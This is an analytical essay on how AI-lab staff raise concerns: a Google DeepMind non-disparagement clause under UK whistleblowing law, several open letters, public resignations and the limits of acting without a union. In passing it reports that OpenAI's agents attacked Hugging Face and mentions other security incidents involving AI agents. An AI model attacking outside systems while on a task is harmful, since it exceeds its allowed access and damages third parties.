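Google could not lawfully use the clause to silence every critic. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a term in an agreement between a worker and her employer void to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure must contain information that tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or harm, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to somebody's health or safety. The worker must also reasonably believe that sharing the information is in the public interest. A risk to the public from an AI model can count,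 because the danger does not have to be to employees.

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI developer in London with a lifetime clause in her contract, and considers making three statements.

She could tell the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, that the company had unlawfully trained a model on patients' records. If she reasonably believed her information was substantially true, the disclosure would almost certainly qualify for protection, and the company could not use the clause against her.

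She could tell a newspaper that managers had hidden test results showing that a model might endanger its users. This kind of information can qualify for legal protection, but the law sets stricter conditions for going to the press. She must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the newspaper must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally, she must also have already reported the problem to her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up if she did. A judge would decide whether she had met these conditions only after she had spoken.

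Finally, she could post online that no AI company should sell its models to an army. Section 43J would probably not help her, because she would be giving an opinion about sales that may be entirely lawful. An English court might hesitate to enforce a lifetime ban on opinions, but to find out she would need money for lawyers and the willingness to risk a court case.

Much of what staff want to say about military AI falls between the second statement and the third. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports Kirsch's view that Google's oversight is not good enough for classified settings, where the company seems largely unable to see how customers use its models. He might be able to support that view with information about a danger, but on its own it is closer to an opinion. Classified work creates a further problem, because a disclosure is not protected if making it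 is a crime, for instance under official secrets law.

One employee, quoted by NDTV from a Washington Post report, reasoned that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people. The clause does have that effect, since few engineers can tell which parts of a contract are legally void. But intimidation may not have been its purpose. The clause could be void for whistleblowing and still have some force against other criticism, and a lawyer may have copied it from a standard agreement without thinking about AI safety. Google could have helped engineers by stating in the clause that it did not restrict protected disclosures.

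### What Google changed

Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. On 30 October, nine days after he and Liguori made it public, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause from its terms for new hires.

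| Who | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | Restriction remains | Google has removed the restriction |
| Existing staff with the clause | Restriction remains | Restriction remains in the contract, but Google says it will not enforce it |
| Former staff with the clause | Does not apply | Restriction remains in the contract, but Google says it will not enforce it |

The spokesperson did not say when Google changed its terms, so the revision may have begun before the publicity. But if Kirsch's account is accurate, his formal complaint had no visible effect for weeks, while two public statements brought a response in days. Google says that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels and that its policies prohibit retaliation. This episode is some evidence that those channels worked slowly even on a complaint about the company's own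 contracts, which its lawyers could have fixed without changing any product or losing any customer.

Google's promise to former staff is valuable, and a court might stop the company from suddenly going back on it. But a researcher who plans to speak in five years would be safer with a signed amendment than with an executive's internal message. Steinhorn reports that by 1 December the company was looking at amending existing contracts. An amendment that lifted the restriction only after employment would put current staff in the same position as new hires, free to criticise Google once they had resigned.

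That remaining restriction could also make it harder for a union to represent them. Chadfield can criticise Google's contracts in public because Google does not employ him. A DeepMind researcher elected to represent her colleagues might have to check her own contract before saying the same thing. British law forbids employers to punish workers for taking part in union activities at an appropriate time. This would probably protect much of what she said as a representative, though she might have to go to a tribunal to prove it. Her union could ask Google to delete the restriction, but Google could refuse to discuss it because the clause does not concern pay, hours or holidays.

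## Open letters and public resignations across companies

In July 2026, a joint letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day from people at several competing AI companies. By that December, two unions had spent about seven months seeking recognition at a single employer, Google DeepMind.

An open letter has no officers or dues, and signing one gives nobody a right to bargain. Somebody writes a text and collects names, and the signatories often do little more together after publishing it. They have no office or budget for managers to take away, but managers can still influence the wording or make employees afraid to sign, so it is worth checking who drafted a letter and who signed it by name.

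### A Right to Warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, grew out of Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI. According to AIWI, his public account of refusing the company's exit agreement started the conversations that brought the signers together. Of the 13 signers, TIME counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name. The letter named no organiser or funder and did not explain how anyone had verified the six anonymous signers.

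The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, if they protect trade secrets.
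4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Android Authority. Altman still sat on that committee, and hotline reports went to the company's own staff, so these measures fell well short of the second principle. OpenAI and Anthropic now both accept anonymous reports, but neither sends them to an independent organisation.

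Companies have made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI had begun dropping its exit terms before the letter appeared, and Anthropic later made a similar promise in its safety framework. Google kept its lifetime clause until autumn 2026 and still restricts current staff. Progress on the third principle is harder to judge because OpenAI says it encourages open debate but fired three researchers in a dispute partly about their contact with outsiders.

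No developer is known to have accepted the fourth principle, which is also the hardest to accept. It would let an employee decide for herself that the company's processes had failed, and then publish its secrets. A company might reasonably want someone else to make that judgement, perhaps the independent organisation described in the second principle.

The letter may have had more effect on lawmakers. Its signers complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cited the letter in 2025, and SB 53 then protected reports of some dangers even when no law had been broken. The scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, which Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount alongside the letter, had drawn attention to the same problem, so the letter may not have caused the change. The Information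 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

### Google and OpenAI staff on weapons and surveillance

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without two limits the company insisted on, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and each risked losing the work to the other if it refused.

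Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. A union at one company could have asked only its own employer to refuse, and that employer could have answered that its rival would take the contract.

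The organisers reportedly had no ties to any AI company, checked that signers worked at Google or OpenAI, and let them withhold their names from the public list. It is unclear whether anyone funded the organisers, though a web page and a form cost little. The Decoder reported an early count of nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. More than 100 Google AI employees separately wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

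The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Fortune's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reports that employees of the two companies supported Anthropic in court in March. On 27 April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google agreed to such work at about the same time.

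The staff therefore failed to get the companies to refuse jointly. They may have made executives more careful about contract terms, but outsiders cannot tell. The signers had not said what they would do if the companies went ahead, so executives could expect some bad publicity and perhaps a few resignations. Around the time of the Google deal, union members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition.

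### Pacing the Frontier

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", went to the US government. Its signers warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

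CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. It is unclear how much money they contributed. A first-day copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. The list gives only an employer for each anonymous signer, so readers have to trust the organisers. The organisers evidently knew the identity of at least one pseudonymous signer. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had preferred his pseudonym.

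The number of signatures later reached 1,293, according to the Financial Express article *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a count from the evening of the launch that compares signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
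| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The last figure is probably too high, because some signers worked in other parts of Google, which employs far more people than the table shows. At Anthropic, more than 90 per cent of staff had not signed, although the chief executive had. That suggests much less pressure to sign than at OpenAI in November 2023, when nearly all staff backed Altman's return. It also means the signers could not claim to represent their colleagues.

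### Did staff persuade the companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the July letter. OpenAI was a little more cautious than Anthropic, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools.

Staff may have persuaded their employers. The signers at OpenAI included its chief scientist and chief research officer, whom no chief executive would want to lose. Management would also have found it awkward to reject a position that hundreds of employees had taken publicly. Leo Gao, another OpenAI signer, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

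But the letter also suited the companies. It called on the government to act and asked nothing of employers, and any resulting limits would presumably bind competitors too. The passage about competitive pressure even gave each company an excuse not to slow down alone. And the letter appeared the week Altman was due to meet senior White House officials.

Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the letter could not have persuaded the company to take that position. Staff may have argued for it internally before June. OpenAI, by Altman's own account, helped shape the petition's language, so an outsider cannot tell from the text which parts came from staff and which from management.

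Altman may also have changed his mind because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed the attack a week before the letter, and Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter understated the danger. For example, he objected that the phrase "To realize AI's potential" made AI sound like a good thing that needed a little extra care. thezvi accepted part of the criticism but argued that fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. That is plausible, and it would explain the mild wording even if management applied no pressure.

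Dated drafts would help settle this. If staff wrote the request first and executives resisted it for weeks, persuasion is the better explanation. If an early draft asked companies to do something costly, and that demand disappeared after OpenAI commented, the letter was partly management's. Later decisions would also help, such as a company giving up a profitable release because signers had asked it to. The best test would be a new letter asking each developer to delay its next model until an outside evaluator approves it. Companies would find that much harder to endorse, and how they treated the signers would also be evidence.

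### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the July letter and resigned six weeks later, on 8 September 2026. In a post on X, he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of focusing on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

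Coxon gave up equity by leaving Anthropic two months before it would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic did not take back anything he had already earned, whereas Kokotajlo had risked losing vested shares at OpenAI. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which answers the common suspicion that AI companies exaggerate their models' dangers to make them sound powerful.

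He wrote with conviction but gave limited evidence. He said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private, a claim outsiders cannot easily check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and kept working there, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger's agreement provides some corroboration and shows that an employee could say such things without resigning. It is weaker evidence that an employee could safely attack Anthropic's own conduct, because the company often warns about the dangers of AI.

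Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement does not let former staff publish trade secrets, and SB 53 does not protect public posts. A researcher who posted alarming test results on X would take a serious legal risk, so the public is likely to hear departing employees' opinions without the supporting documents.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had left in February, planning to study poetry. His resignation letter warned that the world was in peril. PC Gamer ridiculed its vagueness, and readers could hardly tell whether he was accusing his employer of anything. Coxon was clearer, but Fortune (2026) criticised him for appealing mainly to fellow researchers, whom he urged to call for different conditions.

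Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called publicly for slower AI development. The call is weak evidence that Coxon changed Amodei's mind, because Amodei had already signed the July letter and Clubic places the call in the context of a run of security incidents involving AI agents. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch got a more definite result after leaving Google DeepMind, probably because they publicised a contract clause that anyone could read and Google could quickly stop enforcing.

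Resigning also leaves colleagues who share the leaver's concerns with one fewer ally. Coxon can now speak more freely, but he can no longer object in a launch meeting or see the next set of test results. If the most worried researchers leave first, managers will face less opposition inside the company.

### Acting without an organisation

Hundreds of people signed the weapons letter while the Pentagon's talks were still going on. No union could have won recognition and held a vote in that time. Letters can also include people at competing companies, whereas a bargaining unit normally covers one employer. Letter organisers don't need permission from managers or a labour authority.

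Once an open letter is published, nobody can negotiate for its signers. Suppose the US government had answered the July letter by offering talks with China on a six-month limit on training. Dean Ball, who signed at OpenAI, thought an agreement between those two countries would be enough to start with. Another OpenAI signer, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a third opposed stopping. The signers had agreed on a request to prepare tools, but had not elected anyone to decide whether an offer was good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have staff in Washington, could then speak for the cause in ways the signers had not approved.

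Recipients can also ignore a letter. Google had a legal deadline for answering the unions at DeepMind, and when it refused, they could apply to a public body. Pichai had no deadline for answering the researchers who wrote to him in April, and they had nowhere to appeal if he never replied.

Signers who keep their jobs have little protection. American law protects employees who act together over pay and conditions, even without a union, but a letter about weapons or international AI policy may not be covered, and supervisors are excluded. Managers can also see who signed a public letter. Jasmine Wang signed the July letter, which OpenAI endorsed, and OpenAI fired her about two months later. Nothing suggests that her signature was a reason, since senior executives had signed too, but her fellow signers had no representative to send to her dismissal meeting.
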